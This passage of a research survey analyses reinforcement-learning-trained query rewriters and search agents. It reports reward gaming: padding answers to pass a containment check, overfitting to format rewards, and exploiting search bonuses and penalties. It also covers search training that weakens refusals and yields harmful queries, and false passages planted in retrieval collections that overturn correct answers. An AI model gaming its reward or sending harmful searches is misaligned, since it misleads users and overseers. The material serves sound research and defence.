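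| Question set | Original question | DeepRetrieval | Queries with an injected answer | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.9% | 35.5% | 22.1% | performance stayed fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 48.2% | 58.4% | 41.5% | most of the gain disappeared |
| SQuAD | 36.5% | 38.5% | 4.6% | little change |

The injection rates are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5% for the same three sets and doesn't explain the difference. Both versions rank the sets in the same order, and the main finding is unchanged. The rewriter's advantage on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, came mostly from knowing the answers, while on Natural Questions it also gained from better wording.

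On SQuAD, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet injected answers fairly often, but their queries did worse than the original questions. SQuAD's questions already share many words with the passages, so adding a guessed answer helps less. DeepRetrieval rarely injected answers there, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that it learned to adjust how often it injects answers to suit each set of questions.

Whether injection counts as gaming depends on the passages it retrieves. The reward is just as high for a passage that merely contains the answer's words as for one that supports the answer, but only the second helps the user. The removal test can't distinguish between these cases because it rescores the queries with the same answer-string check. It shows that injection raised the score, but someone would have to read the passages to know how much of the gain came from ones that support the answer.

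The test checks only for correct answers, so it counts a query with a wrong guess as free of injection and leaves the guess in the cleaned copy. The rates in the table therefore understate how often the model guesses.

### When the guess is wrong

Given the question "Who wrote God's Plan?", Yuan and colleagues' rewriter for Contriever produced an imaginary encyclopedia entry that began by naming Drake as the song's writer and producer. They present this as an example of the document style that suits Contriever, but it is also knowledge injection, since the rewriter answered the question before the search began. Drake co-wrote the song but isn't one of its credited producers. That mistake probably matters little, because the title, the album and the singer's name in the entry all point to the right article.

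A mistake about the answer can do more damage. Suppose the model wrongly believes that Kendrick Lamar wrote the song and adds his name to the query. Suppose also that the retriever uses BM25, with k₁ at 1.2, on a million documents of average length, where "God's" occurs in 10,000 documents, "plan" in 100,000, and "Kendrick" and "Lamar" in 100 each. An article about the song that repeats both title words ten times gets about 6.1 points for them. A page that mentions Kendrick Lamar once but not the song gets 8.4 points for his name, and would get none of those points without the guess.

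The agent is then searching for support for the error instead of checking it, and its next step may make things worse. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure it calls tunnel vision, in which a misguided early query returns poor results and the agent invents connections in them instead of starting again.

Training optimizes the average reward, so it discourages wrong guesses only if their losses outweigh the gains from right ones. Suppose the labelled passage ranks third for the user's own question, a right guess moves it to first place, and a wrong guess pushes it out of the top ten. Guessing then raises the average nDCG whenever more than half the guesses are right. The searches that get worse are those where the model's memory is wrong, which is also when the user most needs the documents.

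Including a guessed answer in a query can still be reasonable. In hypothetical-document methods, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the retriever looks for real passages that resemble it. The imaginary passage doesn't have to be true, because it only supplies the vocabulary of an answer and the user sees only the real documents. Similarly, someone who half remembers that Drake wrote a song will type "Drake" along with the title, because that is the quickest way to check.

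*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) comes closest to testing this defence. It examined query expansion by language models on three fact-checking benchmarks. On average, retrieval and fact-checking improved only when the benchmark's own evidence supported what the model had written. If false passages were useful for their vocabulary alone, they should have helped too. The paper suggests that the models may have seen the relevant facts in training, which would make the technique look better on these benchmarks than it would on new or obscure subjects.

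This is evidence against the strong version of the defence, but it isn't conclusive. A passage can be true and still contain details that the benchmark's evidence doesn't mention, so the unsupported passages were not all wrong guesses. The study also didn't cover rewriters trained by reinforcement learning. A more direct test would replace each correct injected answer in DeepRetrieval's queries with a plausible wrong one and measure how far the right passage falls in the ranking.

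A second search gives the model a chance to correct a mistake in its first query. One of Yuan and colleagues' examples asks for the month in which the Rolling Stones released an album featuring the musician Jim Price. After the first search, the rewriter flagged that its query might have assumed a May release for "Steel Train", which is not a Rolling Stones album. Its second query dropped the assumption and named three albums from the retrieved text. The example shows that recovery is possible, but a second search brought little improvement on average in the same experiments.

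### Queries and answers that grew too long

When Jiang and colleagues trained DeepRetrieval on PubMed without written reasoning, its queries kept growing. At step 400, the typical high-scoring query was already wordy. By step 600, queries repeated terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times. Responses could not exceed 500 tokens, and the researchers stopped the run early because it had become so slow.

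The repetition itself probably didn't increase the reward, since "A OR A" matches the same documents as "A" in a Boolean query. More likely, long queries scored well early in training because extra alternatives retrieved more of the cited studies, and training then reinforced length in general, which the recall reward didn't penalize. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a local minimum, a poor strategy that small changes don't improve. That is a better description than reward gaming, since the model scored lower than it could have.

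Having the model reason before writing the query raised recall by 13 points and stopped the queries from filling up with repeated terms. A Llama model trained with reasoning wrote noticeably shorter queries than the Qwen model but reached about the same recall, so long queries weren't necessary for a high score. The researchers didn't try penalizing length directly, which might have stopped the growth with less computation.

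Sun and colleagues saw a clearer case of gaming in early runs of ZeroSearch. They rewarded exact matches with the reference answer, and the agent began to write very long answers to improve its chances of including the right one. A truly exact match would have marked these answers wrong because of the extra words, so the check must have accepted any answer that contained the reference.

They replaced this reward with F1:

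F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, "Tom Dumoulin" scores 1, while a 20-word answer that includes his name scores 4/22, or 0.18. Sun and colleagues give no figures from before and after the change. However, the final agents did well in a test that required exact matches, which they could not have done with overlong answers.

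Agents can still game F1, but they gain less. An agent with two candidate cyclists could answer "Geraint Thomas or Tom Dumoulin". If one of them is right, this hedge earns 4/7, or 0.57, slightly more than the average of 0.5 for choosing one at random. Sun and colleagues don't report that their agents did this.

### Rewards for the right layout

A search agent has to mark its queries in a fixed format, or the software won't send them to the engine, so many trainers reward the correct format. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a wrong answer in the right format earned a reward of f, and a correct answer in the wrong format earned 1 − f. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over seven question sets, without and with this format reward.

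| Model size and method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 → 38.9 | 32.5 → 33.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 → 38.2 | 33.6 → 31.9 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 → 43.4 | 38.5 → 37.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 → 42.0 | 39.6 → 37.8 |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9 → 45.9 | 43.3 → 45.6 |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2 → 49.1 | 44.6 → 47.1 |

Jin and colleagues write that the format reward consistently improves performance, but it did so in only 8 of these 12 comparisons. The three largest gains, of 7 to 9 points, were all in base models. On Bamboogle, the small base model trained with PPO rose from 8.8% to 32.3%, which makes sense if it previously couldn't use the search engine properly.

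Jin and colleagues also varied f for the 7B base model. A small value had little effect, and larger values made the training reward rise faster, but accuracy fell when f was too large. They suggest that the agent may have overfitted to the format reward.

The formula makes this plausible. An agent that always uses the right layout and answers a share p of questions correctly earns f + (1 − f) × p on average. With f at 0.8, raising accuracy from 40% to 50% increases the reward only from 0.88 to 0.90. When f is above 0.5, a wrong answer in the right layout earns more than a correct one in the wrong layout. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the agent was gaming the reward, because it may have had too little incentive to improve its answers once the layout was right.

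Jin and colleagues addressed this by keeping f at 0.4 or below. Zhong and colleagues subtracted 0.5 or 1 for a faulty layout and scored the answer only if the layout was valid, which kept the full difference between right and wrong answers among valid outputs. Sun and colleagues used no format reward because their models followed the layout without one.

### Paying an agent to search

Zhong and colleagues also reward searching. An agent earns an extra 0.1 if it has searched at least once and its answer shares at least one word with the reference answer. An agent that could answer correctly without searching can therefore raise its reward from 1 to 1.1 by searching once anyway, though further searches add nothing.

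A second reward is easier to exploit. After each search, the agent writes notes on the evidence it found. If its final answer shares no words with the reference but its notes contain the correct answer, it gets 0.2. The check doesn't compare the notes with the search results, so an agent could fill its notes with guesses from memory. The rewards can also favour a worse answer. When its notes contain the correct answer, an agent that has searched gets 0.15 for a final answer with an F1 of 0.05, but 0.2 for one with an F1 of 0.

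These features could allow gaming, but the results show no runaway searching. With a 3B model, the SIGHT agent averaged 1.71 searches per question, compared with 2.18 for Search-R1, and answered more questions correctly. But SIGHT also inserted hints during training not to repeat queries. Zhong and colleagues' ablation tests removed other components but not the 0.1 bonus, so its own effect is unknown. When they removed the reward for notes, searches fell to 1.50 per question and accuracy fell by less than a point.

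An agent can learn to search needlessly even without such a bonus. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent only on whether its answers were correct. By step 50, it searched on almost every question, including those it could have answered from memory. By the end of training, about half its searches came after it had found enough evidence. These surplus searches aren't reward gaming, because they don't raise the score. Training doesn't penalize them, and some searches help, so the agent has no reason to learn which ones it could skip. In real use, surplus searches add delay and expense.

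### Charging for searches

Tang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a fixed penalty for each search. The number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy dropped below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

For example, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and three searches raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 60%. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, searching earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 on average, while guessing without searching earns 0.2. With a penalty of 0.15, searching earns 0.15, so the agent does better to guess. As the penalty rises, guessing becomes the better choice first on the questions that need the most searches.

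Liu and colleagues had a similar result with PiCA. A penalty on each search sped up learning for the first 40 steps, but the agent then kept shortening its responses to reduce the penalty, and its performance collapsed after step 100. Both papers call this behaviour hacking. The label fits if the total reward rose while the answers got worse, as it would in the example with the higher penalty. If the total reward also fell, training failed. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

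Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by rewarding useful searches as well as penalizing extra ones. A separate model estimates the chance of an eventual correct answer before and after each search, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the search receives log 2, or about 0.69. With this reward added, response lengths stayed stable and training did not collapse. The learned estimate could also be gamed, since a search can raise it without making a correct answer more likely.

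Tang and colleagues kept the penalty but applied it selectively. For each training question, their system samples some attempts with search turned off and others with search turned on. It then decides what to penalize:

- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs a fixed amount.
- If no attempt without search is correct but some with search are, only searches beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt cost anything.
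- In all other cases, searching is free.

Suppose a question needs searching, and the correct attempts used two, three and five searches. With a penalty of 0.1 for each search beyond two, they receive rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.7. A wrong answer never incurs the penalty, so the agent can't raise a failed attempt's reward by searching less. The system repeats the classification throughout training because the model's abilities change. In an earlier run, the share of questions the agent could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

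The penalties begin only after accuracy has stopped improving. With a 3B model, the full method reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. Applying the penalties from the start lowered accuracy to 40.9% and searches to 0.95. When the researchers classified the questions only once, before training, accuracy was 42.8% with 1.07 searches.

The next table compares agents based on the 7B model, with results averaged over seven question sets. StepSearch and HiPRAG are earlier agents that also receive rewards for individual steps, and HiPRAG's reward penalizes unnecessary searches.

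| Agent | Correct answers | Searches per question | Searched although it knew the answer | Searches after finding enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

SAAS made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and was only about a point less accurate. But it still searched on nearly half the questions it could have answered from memory.

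Some of those searches may be worth keeping. The training program classifies a search as unnecessary when answers from memory match stored reference answers, but both can be out of date. The penalty could then train the agent to skip a search that would have found the current answer. An answer from memory also leaves the user without a document to check it against.

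## Safety tests: harmful requests and manipulated documents

The rewards in the experiments so far don't depend on whether a request is harmful. Developers usually deal with harmful requests during instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Search training comes later and normally uses only harmless questions, but it can still change how the model handles harmful ones. A search agent also reads pages by unknown authors, some of whom write more to rank well in search results than to inform readers.

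### Refusals and unsafe queries

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion to search, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The reward depended mainly on the final answer and the format, with only 0.1 extra for a wrong answer when the search had found the correct answer. The experiment therefore mainly tests outcome rewards, not retrieval rewards.

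The researchers then gave the models harmful instructions from four public benchmarks. A language model scored how clearly each response refused, how safe the whole response was and how safe each query was, from 0 to 100 (safest). The scores closely tracked human ratings on 100 sample requests, although people judged the outputs somewhat less safe.

In normal use, refusals changed little. With a local copy of Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal score rose from 91.8 before search training to 92.5 after it. With Google, the score fell from 95.8 to 91.1. The trained model often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. When asked for help with money laundering, for example, it searched for the legal consequences.

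But a model could refuse in words and still write unsafe queries. The table shows scores for the trained models with web search. The last column comes from a test in which the models searched before any refusal. For the two smaller models, it shows the lowest score from several versions of that test.

| Trained model | Refusal, normal use | Query safety, normal use | Query safety, search first |
|---|---|---|---|
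| Llama, 3B | 97.2 | 37.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen, 7B | 91.1 | 64.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, 14B | 94.5 | 22.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen, 32B | 96.0 | 51.0 | 31.5 |

Llama's drop from 37.5 to 11.4, or 69.6%, is the largest in the paper. The smallest Qwen model with local search dropped from 72.3 to 22.7, or 68.6%. The paper's abstract presents the 68.6% as a drop relative to the instruction-tuned model, but it matches the drop from the trained model's own score in normal use. The instruction-tuned models also did badly when a search came first, scoring about 37 for Qwen and between 22 and 28 for Llama. By these figures, search training accounts for a loss of roughly 11 to 16 points, though the comparison is rough because the scores may come from different versions of the test.

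After one harmful query, the trained models also often sent several more, each for a further detail, whereas the instruction-tuned models more often switched to a safer subject. Safety scores for whole responses fell by up to 31.8%. In one version of the test, where a brief refusal preceded the search, Qwen's refusal score stayed at 92.5 but the safety score for its responses fell from 89.5 to 70.9, a drop that checking only for words of refusal would have missed.

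Part of the problem exists before any search training. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models a tool for opening web pages, along with a harmful request and the address of a relevant page. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used the tool for 69.6% of the harmful requests, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model used it for 64.2%. Across the seven models, a third of these tool calls came with a written refusal.

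### Why harmless questions could weaken safety

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to a conflict between two stages of training. Safety training taught the model to redirect harmful requests. Later training on ordinary questions rewarded queries that closely mirror the request, because such queries often find the answer. When the model searches before any refusal, its query mirrors the harmful request instead of redirecting it.

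Their measurements fit this explanation. When the search came first, the similarity between Qwen's queries and the harmful requests rose from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while query safety fell. GRPO reduced query safety more than PPO did, perhaps because it gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

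Mirroring may be only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals even without a search tool. Training a model on the same questions without search would help separate the two effects.

The researchers also looked for the change inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long vector called a hidden state. They averaged the hidden states at the start of a search across harmful requests and subtracted the same average across harmless ones. For Qwen, they got better results by comparing harmful requests with and without the early search. The difference is a direction, d, towards harmful searching.

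Moving the instruction-tuned models' hidden states away from the harmful end of this line raised query safety from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama. The direction therefore affects what the models search for. After 200 steps of search training, the hidden states lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as before training.

### A penalty on the harmful direction

Yang and colleagues turned this direction into a penalty:

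reward = task reward − λ × max(0, h · d)

Here h is the hidden state at the start of a search, both vectors have length 1, and λ is 16. If h · d is 0.04, the deduction is 0.64, nearly two thirds of the reward for a correct answer. If h points away from the harmful end, there is no deduction.

The hidden state comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can avoid the penalty only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own internal representations. The frozen copy reads only the text before the query, so the penalty affects the query's wording indirectly, through the reasoning that leads to it.

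Although the training data contained only ordinary questions, about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell on the harmful side of the boundary, which was enough for the models to learn from. The penalty increased computation per step by 0.3% and had little effect on accuracy. A penalty based on a random direction did not help.

When a search came before any refusal, the penalized Qwen model had a query safety score of 39.7, compared with 37.0 for the instruction-tuned model. For Llama, the scores were 24.8 and 22.5. The penalty therefore reversed the loss of safety from search training, but the models were still unsafe under this condition. The researchers tested the penalty only under the condition that had exposed the problem, and an attacker who knew about the penalty might find a way around it.

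### Search agents and harmful answers

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful final outputs instead of scoring refusals. It compared a model answering from memory, the same model as a search agent, and the agent after PPO training that rewarded correct answers. The agent searched Wikipedia using BM25. The table shows the share of harmful outputs on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful instructions.

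| Model | From memory | Search agent | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 8.8% | 7.9% | – |
| Mistral-NeMo, 8B | 1.9% | 11.2% | – |

Access to search weakens safety more in some models than in others. In the paper's summary, search agents are up to twice as harmful as the models they are built on. This fits the 7B Qwen model well, but Mistral's rate rose almost sixfold from a very low level, and the 14B model's rate hardly changed.

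The effect of training also depended on the method. The 7B agent's rate fell to 20.0% after training with GRPO, whereas Yang and colleagues found GRPO worse than PPO. The two groups measured different things, and Zhan and colleagues added terms to stabilize GRPO, which may have protected some of the earlier safety training.

Harmful outputs were most common when the agent had sent an unsafe query, except on prompts that disguised their harmful purpose. An unsafe query seems to be mostly a sign that the model is already going to comply, because blocking unsafe queries lowered the trained 7B agent's rate of harmful outputs only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe documents lowered it from 36.3% to 35.2%.

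Retrieved text can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers always gave the 7B model documents retrieved with the user's harmful request, the rate was 51.0%, well above the agent's. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even pages warning about a harmful activity raised compliance by an average of 25% over no retrieval, but only when the pages were relevant to the request. Rewarding a rewriter for finding relevant pages might therefore make this problem worse, but these experiments did not test that.

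*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) describes a similar weakening in models that handle images and attributes it partly to the growing amount of tool output, which makes the original harmful request less prominent. Repeating the request to the model just before its final response helped somewhat.

### A reward for safe queries

Zhan and colleagues trained the agent on a mixture of 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 potentially harmful prompts. On the harmful prompts, an unsafe response scored −1.5, and a safe one scored from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it was. A blunt refusal therefore scored lower than a response that explained the legal position or suggested a safe alternative.

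They also scored each query +1 if it was safe and −3.5 if it was unsafe. Each later query counted 0.9 times as much as the one before, and they multiplied the total by 0.01. An unsafe query followed by a safe one therefore scored (−3.5 + 0.9) × 0.01 = −0.026. This is tiny compared with the response score, but it applied at the end of each query, so the training signal reached the query directly.

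The next table shows results for the 7B model with PPO. The first three columns of figures are from StrongREJECT, and the last is the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA.

| Training reward | Harmful outputs | Helpfulness of safe outputs (1–4) | Prompts that led to a search | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 36.3% | 2.24 | 68.6% | 38.3% |
| Full SafeSearch reward | 0.2% | 2.65 | 4.9% | 39.8% |
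| Without query scores | 5.8% | 2.36 | 27.9% | 37.7% |
| Without query or helpfulness scores | 0.2% | 1.61 | 1.4% | 37.0% |

Much of the improvement in safety came from not searching. Even the simplest safety reward, in the last row, nearly eliminated harmful outputs, but it produced unhelpful refusals. The query scores were most useful alongside the helpfulness scores, where they made responses both safer and more helpful. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

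The method worked less well on the 3B model. On WildTeaming, a set of prompts that disguise their harmful purpose, its harmful rate fell only to 48.9%, from 88.6%, even though the safety training used prompts from the same source. The researchers also used the same language model as judge in training and testing. If the agent had learned to write harmful responses that this judge rates as safe, a form of reward hacking, the test would not have detected them.

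### Documents written for the retriever

Authors can adapt their documents to a retriever, just as a rewriter adapts its queries. In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with GRPO. Their method, DocOpt, has a benign purpose. A company could use it to make its own documents easier to find without running a language model for every search.

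For each document, the policy writes several new versions. The training program puts each version into the index in turn, leaves all other documents unchanged and runs a set of queries. The reward is

average change in nDCG@5 on queries the document should answer + average change in nDCG@5 on queries it should not answer

In one example, the policy added explanatory comments to a piece of code, and the document rose from second to first for a relevant query, a gain of 0.37 in nDCG@5. The second term discourages versions that push better documents down in unrelated searches, so an author who only wanted more readers would have no reason to include it.

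This reward, like a query rewriter's, can be computed from the rankings alone. The table shows nDCG@5, multiplied by 100 and averaged over tests on computer code and on scanned or illustrated pages.

| Retriever | Original documents | Rewritten without training | Rewritten after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.68 | 35.54 | 39.06 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 58.35 | 64.23 | 67.94 |
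| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 66.15 | 67.86 | 70.63 |

OpenAI's small retriever did better with rewritten documents than its large one did with the originals. Most of BM25's gain came from the rewriting itself, since code and pictures contain few of the words people search for. Reinforcement learning added about 3 to 4 points for each retriever. On a collection of more than 500,000 ordinary text documents, the small OpenAI retriever gained only 0.23 points over the originals, so the other figures probably overstate how much the method could help with a typical web page.

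Part of what the policy learned was specific to its retriever. Documents rewritten for a small Qwen retriever raised a larger Qwen retriever's score by 1.40 points but lowered the score of OpenAI's small retriever by 1.14. Query rewriters also transferred unevenly, often with much larger losses.

The method is also cheap enough for a large publisher to use. Uzan and colleagues estimate that training the policy and rewriting a million short documents would cost $18.59, not counting the cost of building the final index. However, training requires example queries with known relevant documents, and queries generated by a language model worked less well.

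### Could tuned queries attract manipulated text?

*InceptionRAG* (2026) found that documents planted to attack a retriever still ranked highly after ordinary paraphrasing of the query, so rewriting a query does not in itself protect against such attacks. A rewriter trained to suit a retriever might even increase the risk, because its queries and the manipulated documents would both be adapted to the retriever's biases.

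For example, suppose a retriever adds a topic score to a weighted style score, and the wording of the query determines the weight. A plain question gives a weight of 0.5, but the trained rewriter has learned to write queries that give a weight of 1.

| Page | Topic | Style | Score, plain question | Score, rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant page | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Ordinary competitor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
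| Manipulated page | 2 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4.5 |

If the training collection contains only the first two pages, the rewrite looks like an improvement because it raises the relevant page's lead from 0.5 to 1. Once someone adds the manipulated page, the same rewrite ranks that page first, while the plain question would still rank the relevant page first.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A rewriter may learn to describe the topic more precisely, which helps the relevant page outrank a manipulated one. Authors who optimize their pages probably target the questions people commonly type, so a trained rewriter's unusual queries may not retrieve those pages. A rewriter also cannot worsen a retriever's fixed preferences, such as a preference for short documents.

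Tuning a rewriter to a retriever may raise or lower exposure to manipulated text, but this is an inference, because there appears to be no published direct test. Such a test would add manipulated pages to the collection and count how many reach the top ten with the original questions and with versions rewritten by a model trained with a retrieval reward.

### Tests with unreliable pages

Existing tests mostly cover search agents trained on final answers. Dong and colleagues' *SafeSearch* (2025), which shares its title with a paper by Zhan and colleagues, inserts one unreliable website into real search results and reports that agents are highly vulnerable. It tests the effect of a bad page already in the results, but doesn't test whether a trained query makes such a page more likely to appear.

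*DeepStress* varied how trustworthy sources appeared while keeping their facts correct. Search-R1 answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly at every level of trustworthiness and did not abstain more often when the sources looked dubious. This did no harm in the test because the facts were correct, but it suggests that the agent gives little weight to where a claim comes from. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1's share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

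GPT-5 models declined to answer or kept searching more often than the other agents. *DeepStress* attributes the difference to narrow reinforcement learning rewards, but the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training. One of the other agents, SpiqaDR, has only 3 billion parameters and also learned to search by reinforcement learning, yet it abstained on 38% of questions when the documents were irrelevant.

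In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) made a closer comparison by testing the same model before and after search training. For questions that need several facts, they added to the Wikipedia collection up to eight passages that repeated one false answer in different words, and they left the passage with the true answer in place. Across five base models and seven released search agents, eight false passages overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers.

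The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results with eight false passages, before and after training with a reward for exact answers. It covers questions that each version had answered correctly without the false passages.

| Outcome | Before search training | After search training |
|---|---|---|
| Found the true passage | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Gave the false answer after finding the true passage | 30.8% | 33.7% |
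| Gave the false answer without finding the true passage | 69.7% | 81.9% |

Together, these rates mean that the model gave the false answer about 62% of the time before training and 67% afterwards. The trained agent found the true passage more often, but when it didn't, it was more likely to repeat the false answer. Search training therefore doesn't seem to have simply drawn the agent towards false pages, which should have made it find the true passage less often. With only one false passage, the trained agent adopted the false answer in 35.2% of cases in the paper's main results, compared with 41.9% for the untrained model.

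The false passages worked partly by making the agent stop searching early. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question in the clean collection and 1.89 with eight false passages. Eight passages repeating the true answer reduced searches by almost the same amount, so the agent seems to stop when it finds a stated answer, whether or not it is true.

Training also made agents less likely to abstain when they lacked the evidence to answer. When Yang, Zeng and Li removed the evidence for a question, the untrained model abstained 47% of the time. After 100 steps of training, the rate was between 3% and 14%. An exact-match reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

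False pages can also do damage during training. *SOAR* (2026) replaced some of the correct evidence in the training searches with misleading text. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.08% to 18.23%, and its accuracy fell. The model could answer the affected questions from memory, so the reward may have trained it to rely on memory and ignore the search results.

Yang, Zeng and Li used false passages in training for the opposite purpose. They first trained their agent to imitate searches that continued past the false passages to the original evidence. They then trained it with a small penalty for wrong answers and a bonus for retrieving the true passage and the articles leading to it. With eight false passages, the trained agent adopted the false answer in 28.9% of cases, compared with 58.8% for the untrained model. Its accuracy was still only 16.7%, up from 5.5%.

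The bonus is a form of retrieval reward, so this experiment gives a little evidence about the effect of such a reward when false pages are present. When the model learned from its own example searches, it adopted the false answer in 51.5% of cases with the bonus and 56.0% without it, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. When the examples came from a larger model, the bonus made no clear difference. A retrieval reward did not make the agent more likely to accept false claims here, but unlike most search training, this training included false pages and labels for the true evidence.

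## Observations of deployed systems and the live web

A fixed test collection can't reproduce a deployed search system's real users or the daily changes in its documents and rankings. Companies also run randomized live tests on far more people than a laboratory could recruit. But these tests usually compare whole systems, so they rarely isolate the query rewriter's effect. The companies behind commercial search agents also seldom disclose the rewards they train on.

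### Rewriting queries for advertisers and shoppers

Bing's advertising system was using reinforcement learning to rewrite queries by 2021. Advertisers bid on keywords, and the engine has to match each user's query to keywords with the same meaning. *Diversity driven Query Rewriting in Search Advertising* (Mohankumar, Begwani and Singh, 2021) describes a model called CLOVER, trained to turn queries directly into such keywords, for example "accommodations in london" into "lodging in london uk".

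CLOVER's reward came from a second model, trained on human ratings of 75,000 pairs of queries and rewrites, rather than from search results. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the generator settle on very few rewrites per query, so the researchers rewarded the total score of several different rewrites instead. In offline tests, CLOVER found 3.13 good new keywords per query, fewer than the 3.84 from supervised training, but the other methods had missed 2.16 of them.

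In a live test of CLOVER on Bing that ran for more than two weeks, clicks rose by 12.83%, revenue from these matches rose by 21.29%, and the rate of bad matches fell by 13.97%. These figures are unweighted averages of the English and non-English results, so they aren't changes in Bing's total clicks or revenue. Human judges labelled the bad matches, which makes it less likely that CLOVER had merely learned to score well with the reward model. The test didn't include a supervised generator that added as many keywords, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

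*Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes BEQUE, a rewriter for the shopping site Taobao that learned from search results, though not by reinforcement learning. BEQUE was meant to help with rare queries such as "self-building blind box", which finds few products because sellers write "DIY". The model generated five rewrites for each of 10,000 queries. An offline copy of Taobao's engine ran them, and the model learned to prefer the rewrites with better results.

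The researchers scored the results in three ways. Relevance is the share of a rewrite's products that match the original query. Increment measures how many relevant, high-quality products the rewrite adds. Hit rate measures how many of the relevant products users bought outside search can be found with the query and its rewrite together.

| Training | Relevance (%) | Increment (%) | Hit rate (%) |
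|---|---|---|---|
| BEQUE, imitation only | 62.6 | 133.2 | 15.63 |
| BEQUE, then ranked by increment | 57.7 | 198.7 | 17.27 |
| Reinforcement learning on relevance | 70.0 | 45.1 | 12.42 |
| Reinforcement learning on increment | 42.5 | 75.9 | 14.22 |

The model in the last row did worse than the imitation model even on increment, the measure it was trained to raise. Peng and colleagues suggest that its reward model, which estimated each rewrite's score, didn't represent the search system accurately. The comparison is therefore evidence against training on a poor estimate of the engine's results, not against reinforcement learning on the results themselves.

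BEQUE's rewrites found more products but lost some relevance. Taobao limits the harm to shoppers by combining the products found by the original query and the rewrite, then passing them all to its ranking system, which can place poor matches lower. Users don't have this protection when a rewriter replaces the original query.

Taobao put its query rewriter BEQUE into service in October 2023. In a 14-day live test against the previous rewriter, the size of the gain depended heavily on which queries were counted. BEQUE raised sales by 0.40% over all queries and by 2.96% over the queries it had rewritten, which made up about 27% of page views.

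More recent shopping systems do use reinforcement learning. The rewriter in *Relevance Matters* handled 10% of an online shop's traffic for seven days. Compared with the previous rewriter, it raised the share of visitors who bought something by 0.181% and the share who clicked by 0.082%. The value per visitor rose by 0.106% overall, but 0.24% for common queries, 0.43% for less common ones and 0.49% for rare ones. An ordinary average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the mix of queries may have differed between the two groups of users. Such a difference could easily affect a gain of a tenth of a percent.

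Two other systems suggest queries to shoppers instead of rewriting what they type. *QueryAgent-R1* (2026) rewards suggestions that lead to suitable products, and raised sales by 4.9% in a seven-day test on 1% of traffic. *AIGQ* (2026) describes suggestions on Taobao's home page, which brought 10.31% more attributed orders over 30 days. Both tests changed which searches people made, so their gains aren't directly comparable with a rewriter's.

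*AIGQ* also reports a rare live test related to drift. For ten days, the company compared a model trained daily on the latest clicks with one that was not. Daily training consistently raised the click-through rate, and the paper concludes that it helped the model keep up with changes in user behaviour. But the updated model also had more training, so a better control would have received the same number of updates using old clicks.

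### Training on a live engine

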